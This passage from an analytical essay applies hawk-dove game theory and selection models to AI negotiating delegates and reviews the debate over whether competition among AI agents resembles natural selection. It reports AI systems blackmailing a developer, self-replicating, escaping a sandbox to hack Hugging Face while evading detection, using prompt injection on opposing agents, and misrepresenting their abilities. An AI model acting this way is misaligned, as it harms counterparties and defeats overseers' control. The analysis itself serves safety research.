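
An aggressive agent can claim to be peaceful as easily as a peaceful one can, so the claim alone proves nothing. A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a certain key, which helps to attach a reputation to the right agent but doesn't show how that agent will behave. Two agents can also compare fingerprints of their files to see whether the files are identical. But an agent may show one file and run another, so someone else, such as the operator of the data centre or the maker of a secure chip, has to vouch for what is running.

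Knowing another delegate's exact weights and instructions would not be enough to predict how it will act in a dispute, because nobody can yet work that out from a model's weights. A delegate could run a copy of the other's model and test it, but the real one may also have memories and new orders from its principal. The copy may also behave differently if it recognises the test.

Principals also have good reasons to object to inspection. A buyer's instructions may contain the highest price the buyer would pay, so a delegate that shows them loses its bargaining power. It would be better for the delegate to prove a single fact, such as that its instructions forbid attacks on other agents' accounts, without revealing the rest. Hammond and colleagues include mutual transparency, privacy-preserving monitoring and secure interaction protocols in their list of research directions. For now, a delegate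 can often establish who it is dealing with, but rarely what the other will do in a conflict.

### How assortment changes the share of hawks

Two copies of one model may not need to inspect each other, because each already has access to a very similar agent, itself. Kinship can also reduce aggression even when the agents know nothing about each other, because an aggressive disposition does worse when the agents that share it often meet and harm one another.

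Biologists describe this with a number r, the probability, beyond chance, that an agent meets one of its own kind. If x is the share of hawks, a hawk meets another hawk with probability r + (1 − r)x and a dove with probability (1 − r)(1 − x). A dove meets another dove with probability r + (1 − r)(1 − x). Multiplying by the payoffs and subtracting the dove's average from the hawk's gives

(1 − r)(V − xC)/2 − rC/2.

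At r = 0 this is the familiar difference (V − xC)/2. Hawks and doves earn the same when

x = V/C − r/(1 − r).

With V = 4 and C = 10, the share of hawks falls from 40% at r = 0 to 15% at r = 0.2, and reaches zero at r = V/(V + C), or about 0.29. Preemptors could invade a population of retaliators when s was below the same value. The thresholds match because a rare hawk among doves fights with probability r and otherwise takes the prize, so it earns 4 − 7r, just as a preemptor among retaliators earns 4 − 7s.

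The result changes if the population doesn't consist of fixed types but of agents that each escalate with some probability p. Suppose a newcomer escalates slightly more often. It gains in proportion to (V − pC)/2 from its own extra aggression, but loses r(V + pC)/2 because the copies it meets are more aggressive too. The two balance at

p = V(1 − r)/(C(1 + r)).

| r | Share of hawks, fixed types | Encounters that end in a fight | Chance of escalating, varying agents | Encounters that end in a fight |
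|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 16% | 40% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 10% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 5% | 27% | 7% |
| 0.29 | 0% | 0% | 22% | 5% |

Agents of the second kind escalate less often as r grows but don't stop until r reaches 1. Baker and colleagues also distinguish the two versions, which are known to give different results between relatives. A language model that escalates in some disputes and not in others is probably closer to the second version, so the prediction that hawks disappear at 0.29 may be too optimistic for AI delegates.

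Eavesdropping also removes much of the benefit. When r = 0.2 and agents can watch each other's disputes, Baker and colleagues' model gives 15% hawks, as before, but 72% eavesdroppers and 13% doves. Fights occur in 23% of encounters, compared with 5% without eavesdropping, and the average payoff is 0.86 instead of 1.76. At r = 0.29 hawks also disappear in this version, but the eavesdroppers still fight each other in almost a fifth of encounters. Doves take over completely only at a higher r.

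### Where copies would meet more often than by chance

Popularity alone doesn't give a model a high r, which depends on how much more often copies meet than their share of delegates implies. If half of all delegates run on one model and meetings are random, half of that model's encounters are with its own copies, yet r is zero. If a fifth of every delegate's dealings took place inside a closed marketplace where all agents were of its own kind, and the rest were random, r would be 0.2.

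r has to refer to the disposition, not the model, because two copies with different instructions may behave as a hawk and a dove. Suppose that, beyond what chance would produce, a third of a delegate's dealings are with copies of its own model and 60% of those copies share its disposition. Then r is only 0.2, the product of the two.

Identity checks could be used to raise r. A delegate that refused to deal with unverified agents would meet more of its own kind, and so would the agents it refused. Hawks would then have to deal with other hawks more often.

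### Copies that work for rivals

In biology, relatives share genes, so a gene that makes an animal spare its relatives also protects copies of itself. Copies of an AI model resemble each other even more closely than relatives do, but the comparison fails when they serve different people. If one copy represents a landlord and another a tenant, one principal gains at the other's expense, and the agents' identical weights don't benefit either of them. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning agents with different actors doesn't prevent conflict if those actors' interests diverge.

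The formula for the share of hawks requires only that people copy agents that do well and that hawks meet hawks more often than by chance. Copies don't have to care about each other. The more serious problem is who decides to become a hawk.

When an animal inherits an aggressive mutation, its siblings often inherit it too, so it meets more aggression in return. But a principal who rewrites one delegate's instructions doesn't change anyone else's agent. In the population with r = 0.2 and 15% hawks, everyone earns 1.76, and a dove meets hawks in 12% of its encounters. If one principal turned a dove into a hawk and it kept meeting the same partners, it would earn 0.12 × (−3) + 0.88 × 4 = 3.16. Other users would notice and copy the change, and the peaceful group would gradually fill with hawks.

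Assortment has its full effect when a developer changes the model for all its customers at once, because the aggressive copies then meet each other. It would also work if aggressive agents quickly lost access to peaceful partners. Kinship is therefore more likely to restrain developers, who decide for many copies, than principals who decide for only one.

Some principals would not want such restraint anyway. If a buyer's and a seller's agents bargained less hard because they were copies, at least one client would have reason to complain. Hammond and colleagues treat cooperation between agents that are supposed to compete as a distinct failure, which they call collusion.

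Mildness between copies also doesn't show how they will treat others. Suppose a delegate shares the prize with copies of its own model and escalates against all other agents. In the ordinary mixture of hawks and doves, it earns 1.2 against others, as every agent does, and 2 against its copies, so it spreads. If two rival models both behave this way and each has half the market, half of all encounters end in a fight and the average payoff is −0.5. A dove would do better, earning 0 against both.

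Once one of the two models becomes slightly more common, it earns more because it meets its own copies more often. It then grows, and the fighting continues, until the other model is gone. If an observer tested either model only against its own copies at the start, every dispute would end peacefully.

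## The dispute over whether competition among AI agents is natural selection

In every model so far, delegates that earn more leave more copies. In practice, people decide which agents keep running, and they can refuse to copy an agent they dislike however much it earns. Hawks could spread even though nobody wants them if competition among AI agents works like natural selection, but if it works more like breeding, people could get rid of hawks much as dog owners get rid of animals that bite.

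### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks, an AI researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will favour selfish AI agents whatever their makers intend. He first claims that AI development will meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection. He expects many different agents rather than one dominant system, because armies, firms and private users have different needs and will adapt general models to them. He also expects later agents to resemble earlier ones, since developers reuse architectures, data and training environments even when they train a model from scratch. Finally, he expects some agents to spread further than others because buyers prefer them and rivals imitate them.

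Hendrycks argues that selection should favour selfishness. In his example, firms give their agents goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with side-constraints such as "don't break the law". A less responsible firm changes the constraint to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent may seldom break the law, but it outperforms the stricter agent because it can do so when doing so is useful. Firms that keep the stricter constraint lose ground, and others copy the more successful agents. Hendrycks expects the same process to favour agents that are hard to switch off, because firms are more likely to retire systems they can easily do without.

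Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own traits, often at others' expense, with or without bad intentions. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again, and a gene for sparing all cubs would soon vanish. Hendrycks fears that AI agents under this kind of selection could end up in permanent conflict, which would harm both them and people.

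Hendrycks doesn't think that people can prevent this by choosing well-behaved agents. One careful developer cannot stop the others, and Hendrycks sees a long record of developers giving up control for performance. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but later deep-learning systems are far more opaque. Firms also stop checking an agent that has worked for months without correction. Later, AI systems may design their own successors, and generations could follow one another within minutes. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented global coordination could suspend the competition, and he also proposes limits on what agents may do and institutions that encourage cooperation.

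The example of the side-constraints is convincing for an agent that works alone, but in a dispute the other side may respond to what an agent is willing to do. Suppose that in a tenth of its disputes a delegate meets an opponent that cannot hit back. A delegate that always shares the prize earns 2 per dispute, while one that takes the whole prize whenever that is safe earns an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2. But if more than one partner in eleven recognises the second delegate and refuses to deal with it, the first earns more.

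Selfishness alone also does not predict conflict. Hendrycks points out, following Maynard Smith, that a population of pure altruists is unstable, and hawks can always invade doves in the hawk-dove game. But retaliators and agents that respect ownership are selfish too, and both can keep hawks out while hardly ever fighting. Hendrycks is pessimistic about reciprocity between AIs and people because selfish humans need one another, while AIs might eventually not need humans. Two delegates of similar ability can still harm each other or refuse each other business, so retaliation could restrain them even if it would fail between a far superior AI and a person.

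### The comparison with domestic animals

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that the conditions are only a minimum and that populations that meet them can be more or less Darwinian, an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the clearest cases, small variations accumulate, offspring inherit from one or a few parents, and nobody chooses who reproduces. In AI development, by contrast, engineers make large changes on purpose, firms borrow improvements from each other, and people decide which systems to release.

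Boudry and Friederich put most weight on the fact that developers choose which AI systems to release. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Lewontin's conditions still hold in such a population, but the outcome depends on what the breeders want. Many breeds of dog are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding. People control AI systems even more completely, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Other things being equal, Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness or deceit.

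Hendrycks argues from selection in general to the traits that selection produces in wild animals. In his appendix he sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection as theoretically unimportant. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference does not affect whether a population evolves, but they object, with good reason, that it matters a great deal for which traits evolve.

The comparison with domestic animals is less reassuring about fights between agents than about obedience. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention pit bull terriers and rottweilers, which people bred to be vicious, at least towards other animals and strangers, and they warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". A delegate can likewise obey its principal while being ruthless towards other delegates. The principal often has a reason to keep such a delegate, because the principal gets the flat or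 delivery slot it wins. If every principal picks whichever disposition serves them best, the population still settles at 40% hawks.

Users can select for ruthless delegates without wanting them. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders aim at a trait, from unconscious selection, in which they favour certain animals and change the breed without meaning to. A user who keeps whichever delegate gets the best deals, without asking how, is selecting unconsciously in Darwin's sense.

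Breeding for meekness is also risky, because if the large developers turned nearly all their models into doves, a few principals who preferred hawks would do very well. Developers who wanted a peaceful market would have to select retaliators instead, which is harder because retaliators and doves behave alike until they are attacked.

### Evolvable AI and the exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, took up the argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They argue that selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.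 One of their examples is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

They therefore agree with Boudry and Friederich that it matters who controls reproduction, but they doubt that people will keep control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports their argument that animal breeders selected for traits that left human control intact, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape.

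Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answered that chess computers have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. PNAS published a shorter version of his essay as a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*. The chess example counts against the idea that greater ability automatically brings a drive to dominate. It is less useful for judging delegates, because a chess program can act only on the board, while a delegate has accounts, money and rivals.

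Müller and colleagues also object that AI has no single breeder. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them. A firm may select for docility, but platforms can later select the same model for engagement, and criminals can select it for use in attacks. Boudry replies that dog breeds and medieval crops also came from thousands of uncoordinated breeders, and that varied tastes among breeders make it less likely that all AIs converge on one aggressive type.

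This reply only partly applies to conflict. Dog breeders with different tastes can all get the dogs they want, because one person breeding poodles doesn't stop another from breeding sheepdogs. But when two AI agents try to get the same flat for their principals, only one can succeed, and principals who differ in everything else still want to win.

Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving towards an ecosystem. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and then tests it. Boudry points out that people chose the tests, which are coding benchmarks, so the agents reproduce only by meeting human standards. The agents also have no opponents, so their evolution gives little direct evidence about aggression.

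Boudry argues that models trained on human writing will produce deceptive or threatening text wherever it fits the story, and that such behaviour probably lowers a model's fitness because laboratories respond by retraining it. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that deception gives an AI system leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. They cite an article by M. S. Smith in *IEEE Spectrum* about an AI agent that blackmailed a developer.

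Selection can spread a habit of making threats whatever its origin, so Boudry's point about retraining is the more important one. It holds when developers find out what their models do, but an agent usually threatens another principal's agent, and its developer may never hear of the threat.

Müller and colleagues add that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. If a delegate attacks in one dispute in a thousand, a developer that watches a hundred disputes has about a 90% chance of seeing no attack. After release, a million disputes would include about a thousand attacks. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals by behaviour for millennia without understanding genetics. That is true, but a breeder could watch a dog for years, and an attack on a neighbour's animals was hard to miss.

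Boudry also believes that a desire for dominance must either be programmed or arise over thousands of generations of blind selection. But a principal can make a delegate aggressive with a line in a prompt, and selection then only has to multiply it. Under the replicator equation, hawks in the running example grow from one in a thousand to a fifth of the population in about three units of time. If payoff affected copying only a hundredth as strongly, this would take about 315 units.

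### How people replace agents now

The comparison with breeding fits developers best. When a developer retires a model, it withdraws every copy it runs, and it can weigh safety alongside ability and cost in making that decision. Developers probably give little weight today to how a model's copies fared in disputes with other agents, so these decisions may do little to select for either aggression or restraint.

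Users who switch products know their own results better than the developer does, but they usually know less about how the agent achieved them. Like breeders, they control which agents reproduce, but they choose mainly by success. If a hawk and a retaliator earn the same amount, such a user has no reason to prefer the retaliator.

Copying prompts and configurations involves the least supervision. A successful instruction can spread between firms without anyone's approval. It may also work as well on a new model as on the old one, so retiring a model might not remove the disposition. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, replacing prompts was enough to change a population's behaviour within 25 rounds.

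Few agents have to pay their own running costs, so a principal can keep a delegate that loses money. An agent that had to cover its own computing bill would lose this protection. If every agent paid the same upkeep, hawks would gain no further advantage over doves, because the difference between their earnings would stay the same. But an agent could continue without anyone's approval, so nobody would ask how it had earned the money.

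Such an agent would belong to an ecosystem only if it could also make copies of itself. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and one by Air and colleagues in which models made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that this ability did not evolve, but they think it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. For that to happen, the copies would also have to meet Lewontin's conditions.

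A reader who commented on Boudry's second essay thought the boundary no longer held. Agents built on OpenAI models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, using many short-lived sandboxes to avoid detection. The reader described this as self-preservation and replication in practice. The incident is serious evidence that agents can attack outsiders without being told to. But temporary copies leave no descendants unless somebody reuses their prompts, memories or weights. A developer that rewarded successful attacks during training would be breeding attackers, even if unintentionally.

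### When breeding gives way to undirected selection

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, respond to Müller and colleagues with a practical test. They propose that regulators ask whether an agent system contains a working evolutionary loop, and list five properties to check:

- The system can start new copies on its own.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later copies.
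- It can change what it passes on, for example by rewriting or merging it.
- Rewards, market performance or survival favour some versions over others.
- It can reach browsers, cloud computers or other outside resources.

A delegate with a browser and a lasting memory already has some of these properties. It usually stays domesticated because it needs a person to start new copies. Selective breeding can weaken even while people still approve each copy, if they no longer look at how the agent behaves. Boudry and Friederich describe house cats as incompletely domesticated because most choose their own mates, and a population of delegates could be in a similar state for a long time.

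Partial control can also favour agents that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose people withdraw delegates that they catch attacking, which lowers hawks' average payoff by 2 per encounter. If hawks make up a share x of the population, their lead over doves falls from 2 − 5x to −5x, so they die out. If some hawks hide their attacks well enough to lose only 0.5, however, their lead is 1.5 − 5x. The easily recognised hawks still die out, but the evasive ones settle at 30% of the population, only a quarter below the hawks' original share of 40%.

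Müller and colleagues conclude that control of AI reproduction has to be absolute. This is reasonable for agents that copy themselves, since one lineage that escapes can grow again. In the example, less control is enough when a person still has to approve each copy, because hawks disappear if the expected penalty for attacking is 2 or more, even if some attacks go unnoticed.

Boudry also expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, through accident or malice. He compares them with computer viruses, which defenders have had to fight for decades but which haven't caused a catastrophe, and he wants docile AI systems to hunt down the feral ones. These hunters could be docile only towards people, because a dove would give way to the first feral agent that escalated. They would need to behave more like retaliators.

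Agents that control their own copying might not evolve blindly. Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent agents could plan their successors and weed out unwanted traits. Whether such a population became peaceful would depend on the traits the agents wanted in their successors, and a rational agent might well prefer a successor that wins.

### What each side would accept as evidence

According to Boudry, a truly Darwinian case of deception would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and deceptiveness would have to be heritable and bring success in the environment where the agents compete. The same test works for aggression, with hawks in place of deceptive agents and doves or retaliators in place of honest ones.

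Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against irreversible harm. They don't name an observation that would reassure them. Boudry objects that the principle neglects the benefits people lose by not using a technology, such as nuclear energy. More data would not settle this part of the disagreement. Even so, Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

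Evidence could help more with delegates that people still control. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering system prompts, memories, tools and merged models. If researchers could combine these records with reports of disputes, they could count how many copies aggressive and peaceful delegates leave. Hendrycks's argument implies that aggressive delegates should leave more copies even where developers and principals try to prevent it. If domestication works as Boudry and Friederich describe, aggression should increase mainly where principals ask for it and decline once breeders notice and dislike it.

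Unconscious selection would be the hardest case to classify, because aggression would spread against people's stated wishes, as Hendrycks predicts, even though a person had approved every copy, as Boudry and Friederich emphasise. To recognise it, researchers would also need to know what each principal knew about how the delegate won its disputes.

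## What markets and elimination contests reward

A principal who copies successful delegates must decide whether success means earning a lot, earning more than competitors, or just staying out of trouble. In a large population the first two measures favour the same dispositions, so the earlier sections did not need to separate them. They favour different dispositions when a delegate has only a few rivals, and a rule for discarding agents can favour yet another.

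### Beating a few rivals

Suppose ten delegates each have one dispute with every other, with V = 4 and C = 10 as before. Four of them are hawks. Over nine disputes, each hawk earns 15 and each dove earns 10. If one dove became a hawk, it would earn only 8, so its principal has no reason to want the change. But the four original hawks would drop from 15 to 8, and the remaining doves from 10 to 8. The new hawk would lose 2 but draw level with rivals that had been 5 ahead.

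*An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite*, a letter in *Nature*, defines spite as harming oneself in order to harm another more. Selection can favour spite because people who copy the better earners are judging agents by their relative earnings. If four of ten agents are hawks, the hawks earn more than the doves, so people copy hawks until there are five.

Hawks and doves earn the same when the number of hawks is one more than 40% of the group. The extra hawk is needed because no agent meets itself, so each hawk faces one fewer hawk than each dove does. At that point, hawks make up 60% of a group of five, 50% of a group of ten and 45% of a group of twenty, but only 40.1% of a group of a thousand.

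Maynard Smith's definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) assumes an infinite population, so it misses this effect. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the definition to finite populations. The basic requirement is that a single newcomer must not earn more than the established agents do while it is there. A newcomer can therefore succeed by lowering their payoffs or by raising its own.

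The effect is largest when all the rivals want the same prize. Suppose four delegates compete for a contract worth 100. Each spends money to win it, and its chance of success equals its share of the total spending. Economists call this a Tullock contest. If each delegate spends 18.75, it wins a quarter of the time and earns 25 − 18.75 = 6.25 on average. None of them could earn more by changing only its own spending, so self-interested delegates would keep spending that amount.

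Now let one delegate spend 25. It wins 30.8% of the time and earns 5.8, which is less than before, but the other three earn only 4.3. If people copy whichever delegate earned most, higher spending spreads. It stops at 25 each, where the four together spend the whole value of the prize and earn nothing on average. To check that this is stable, let one delegate spend x while the others spend 25. Its earnings minus those of a rival are

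−(x − 25)²/(x + 75),

which is never positive. The delegate could raise its own earnings from 0 to 1.8 by cutting its spending to 11.6, but its rivals would then earn 3.9 and people would copy them instead.

Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, showed that stable behaviour in these contests exists, differs from self-interested behaviour and can lead contestants to spend more in total than the prize is worth. Such overspending requires increasing returns to spending. For example, if doubling one's spending multiplies the odds of winning by 2.3 instead of 2, four delegates competing for a prize of 100 each spend 30 when behaviour is stable, for a total of 120. A delegate that dropped out would avoid an average loss of 5, but its three rivals would then earn an average of 3.3 each, so it would still fall behind them.

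Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, objects that imitation of this kind is implausible because it can lead people to act in ways that are not individually rational. This is a strong objection for agents acting for a principal, because a principal who loses money in every contest can stop entering, whatever the competitors earn. Spending the whole prize seems more likely where principals have investors or managers who judge them by rank.

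Stable spending also depends on the size of the market. If the four competitors come from a pool of 100 delegates who meet at random, it is 18.9, almost the self-interested amount, because harming three rivals hardly changes a delegate's position relative to the other 99. Spite is therefore a much greater danger among a few large suppliers that meet constantly than among millions of households.

Selection by rank can also prevent peaceful settlements. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, applied Schaffer's definition to small sets of players, such as the countries of one region, that can accept a division of resources or fight. Evolutionarily stable players reject some divisions that self-interested players would accept. The extreme case is a market with only two delegates. If one offers to keep 2.1 of the prize and give the other 1.9, a self-interested opponent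 accepts, since a fight would bring −3. But a delegate whose survival depends only on being ahead of the other should refuse, because the deal leaves it 0.2 behind, while a fight between equals leaves it level on average.

### Avoiding elimination

A principal who has no ranking of agents may keep one until something goes wrong. What the principal counts as failure can then determine whether it keeps an aggressive or a restrained agent, even if both have the same average payoff.

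In the stable mixture of 40% hawks and 60% doves, both types average 1.2 per dispute, but hawks' payoffs vary more. A hawk wins the prize 80% of the time and is injured the other 20%, while a dove wins the prize 30% of the time and otherwise gets nothing. After ten disputes, about 32% of hawks have a negative total, and no doves do. Totals above 25 occur for 38% of hawks, compared with 1% of doves.

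Two principals might both say they keep what works, but one who discards delegates that lose money will discard only hawks, while one who keeps only the top performers will keep hardly any doves. Rules based on individual disputes differ just as much. If principals drop a delegate after its first serious injury, only 11% of hawks last ten disputes. If they drop it after three failures in a row, 34% of doves but fewer than 1% of hawks are dropped after their first three disputes.

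In an elimination contest, the organiser removes the lowest earners after each round, and the behaviour this rewards depends on how many agents leave. Playing safe is enough to survive when few leave, but when most do, only agents that take risks and get lucky remain. Elimination also gives agents a reason to attack, because an agent about to come last can save itself by pushing one rival's earnings below its own.

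### Sending a tougher agent

A principal can choose a delegate in advance as well as judge one after the fact, and the best choice may be a delegate tougher than the principal. Economists call this strategic delegation.

Suppose a landlord would accept any rent above 1,000 a month and a tenant would pay up to 1,400. Two ordinary delegates might settle on 1,200. If the landlord instead sends a delegate that refuses anything below 1,350, and the tenant's delegate can see this, the tenant's best reply is to accept 1,350, since the tenant still gains 50 and would gain nothing without a deal. The landlord earns 150 more each month by using an agent that would reject rents the landlord would accept.

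The advantage depends on the other side knowing about the instructions. If the tenant's delegate can't see the landlord's instructions, it holds out for 1,200 as usual, the talks fail, and the landlord misses out on a gain of 200. The instructions must also be binding, because a tenant who suspects the landlord will quietly relax them after a refusal has good reason to refuse.

In the hawk-dove game, a principal who can show that it has already sent a hawk collects 4, because the other principal does best to send a dove. If both choose at the same time, the choice of agents is a hawk-dove game too, and two principals who both send hawks lose 3 each. If nobody can see the agents' types, a hawk in the stable mixture earns 1.2, the same as a dove.

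This result complicates proposals to let delegates inspect each other. Inspection can help peaceful agents find one another, but it also lets principals gain by sending agents that visibly refuse to compromise. Today, delegates can rarely prove how they will act in a conflict, which limits both effects.

Principals also gain from having a more capable agent. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in retail price negotiations than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's. It also describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but whose agent negotiated a discount on the usual price of about $1,000 and bought the phone for $900. Anyone who ranked agents by discount would have counted this as a success.

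### The negotiation competition

The best evidence on which negotiating styles succeed between AI agents comes from a competition at MIT. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues invited people from around the world to write prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so they differed only in their instructions. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Each agent faced every other in both roles, for 392 negotiations per exercise. Including a preliminary round in which 254 agents bargained over a used table, the competition produced 180,098 negotiations.

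The researchers had another language model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 on how much it emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the prompts, and these ratings largely agreed with the model's scores.

The table shows how much an agent's average result changed with 50 extra points of warmth or dominance. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant. A failed negotiation counted as 0 dollars in the price exercises and 500 points in the employment exercise.

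| | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, when a deal was reached | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, when a deal was reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used table | +$6 | −$6 | −$1* | +$0.50* |
| Used chair | +$3 | −$1* | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points | +26 points* | +28 points |

Warm agents accepted slightly worse terms but reached more deals. In the employment exercise, agents averaged about 2,140 points with a deal and 500 without one, so giving up 33 points is worthwhile if it saves one deal in fifty. In the rental exercise, where 37% of negotiations failed, 50 extra points of warmth were worth 226 negotiation points, a little more than the standard deviation between agents.

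Warmth and dominance together explained at most about 1% of the variation between individual results in money or points, so a principal would need to average over hundreds of negotiations to tell which style is better. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of warmth, because people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other respects.

Among the 157 entrants who submitted agents in both rounds, the second agent was on average colder and more dominant than the first, even though warmth had helped in the first round and the entrants had seen how their agents performed. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many participants had assumed a ruthless agent would do best. If principals choose agents because they believe toughness works, competition between principals could make agents harsher even if harshness gives no advantage.

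The scoring rules also mattered. An agent called Inject+Voss was among the best at claiming value. It used prompt injection, placing instructions in its messages for the other model to follow, to make opponents reveal what they would offer. It then objected to anything worse. Its opponents' ratings of the encounter put it in the bottom 12% of agents, which hurt its overall position because the competition counted those ratings. In a market of strangers where only money counts, poor ratings would not have held it back.

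The agent that earned the most points in the employment and rental exercises was not especially ruthless, and its opponents gave it the second-highest ratings of any agent. Its prompt told it to work through its goals, limits and likely concessions before each negotiation, in notes hidden from the other side.

These results do not show that doves would win. They fit a dove no better than they fit a retaliator that starts politely but can walk away, since a warm agent can still refuse a bad offer. Apart from injecting instructions, walking away was the worst an agent could do to another. The agents had no memory of earlier negotiations, and nobody replaced the losers with copies of the winners.

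### Traits that nobody pays for

Selection can change a trait that no principal looks at. The clearest demonstration with language models is the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues. In the version that charged one currency unit per output token, answers grew shorter, but accuracy also fell from 37% in the first round to 10% in the last, although the payment rule did not include accuracy.

The reason is that the tasks were of the form (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), which Claude Sonnet 4.6 solves far more reliably when it writes out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, average output and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.82. Biologists call two traits correlated when a shared cause makes them change together, so that selection for one also changes the other.

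Accuracy and answer length also rose together in the market that fined wrong answers and charged nothing for output, where the average answer grew from 312 tokens to 443. The neutral version, a control with no payments, ended at 67% accuracy and 383 tokens, so the drop to 10% looks even larger. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes to selection, but not the longer answers in the market that fined errors, which did not differ significantly from the control.

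The evolved prompts show what people in such a market would have been copying. In the market that charged for output, late prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In the other market, agents received instructions to double-check their calculations. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the payment rules and was instructed only to vary the text.

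By the end, the agents in the market that charged for output still used 160 tokens on average, but each answer earned only enough to cover 100. An agent that used 160 tokens every round would lose 60 units a round and go bankrupt in its seventeenth round, so selection had probably not finished. The agents had already lost most of their ability to do the job.

The experiment used a single model and a pair of traits that the researchers already knew to be linked. It is an open question whether aggression is similarly linked to something principals pay for, most obviously toughness over price. If the instructions or training that make a delegate hold out for a better price also make it readier to threaten, principals who pay only for good prices would end up with threatening delegates. In the simplest model of correlated traits, selection that raises one trait by one standard deviation raises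 the other by a number of standard deviations equal to their correlation. With a correlation of 0.3, a population that became two standard deviations tougher on price would become 0.6 standard deviations more aggressive.

Markets may also reward delegates that cost less to run, which could favor either aggression or restraint. A retaliator has to check whether it was really attacked, and checking takes tokens. A delegate that skips this check to save money might retaliate after every misunderstanding, or it might ignore all attacks, like a dove.

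Developers could look for links between traits before any selection. In the neutral version of the experiment, output and accuracy already had a correlation of 0.78, so the link came from the model and not from the market. Developers could write several hundred varied prompts for a delegate, measure its price toughness and readiness to attack under each, and calculate the correlation.

In other experiments, competition rewards a bad trait without anyone intending it. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a bidding arena by Ying and colleagues (2026), in which agents competed for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on their performance. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, and the lying itself won them more contracts. The change happened within each agent, so it was learning in the sense used earlier. Selection would have added to it only if clients had then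 copied the winners.

In an experiment by El and Zou (2025), agents trained to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting also behaved more harmfully. The harmful behaviour may itself have pleased the audience, or it may have accompanied another trait that did. If the behaviour itself wins customers, they have to learn to detect it, but if it only accompanies a trait they want, a developer may be able to separate the two.

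### Deviations too small for buyers to notice

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) uses a model of competing firms to examine how far buyers can eliminate bad agents by noticing them and no longer paying for them. Each firm owns a machine and decides how much electricity to give it. The software divides the machine's output between copies of the machine and goods for people. An efficient machine makes exactly one copy, to replace itself, and devotes the rest of its output to goods. Occasionally a copying error produces a machine that makes slightly more copies and fewer goods.

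If buyers can see each machine's software exactly, they can pay nothing for machines that make too many copies of themselves. Firms then have no reason to give those machines much electricity, so the machines make few copies and don't spread. If buyers can't see the software at all, every machine sells at the same price and receives the same electricity, and the machines that make more copies take over. The only stable outcome is then one in which machines produce only more machines and people consume nothing.

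Ely and Szentes prove that if buyers see a nearly exact but noisy signal of how many copies a machine makes, the only stable outcome is still the one with no consumption, however small the noise. A slight deviation brings a slight advantage in copying, but it changes the signal so little that the price hardly responds. As the deviation shrinks, the price response shrinks much faster than the advantage, so selection always favors a small enough deviation.

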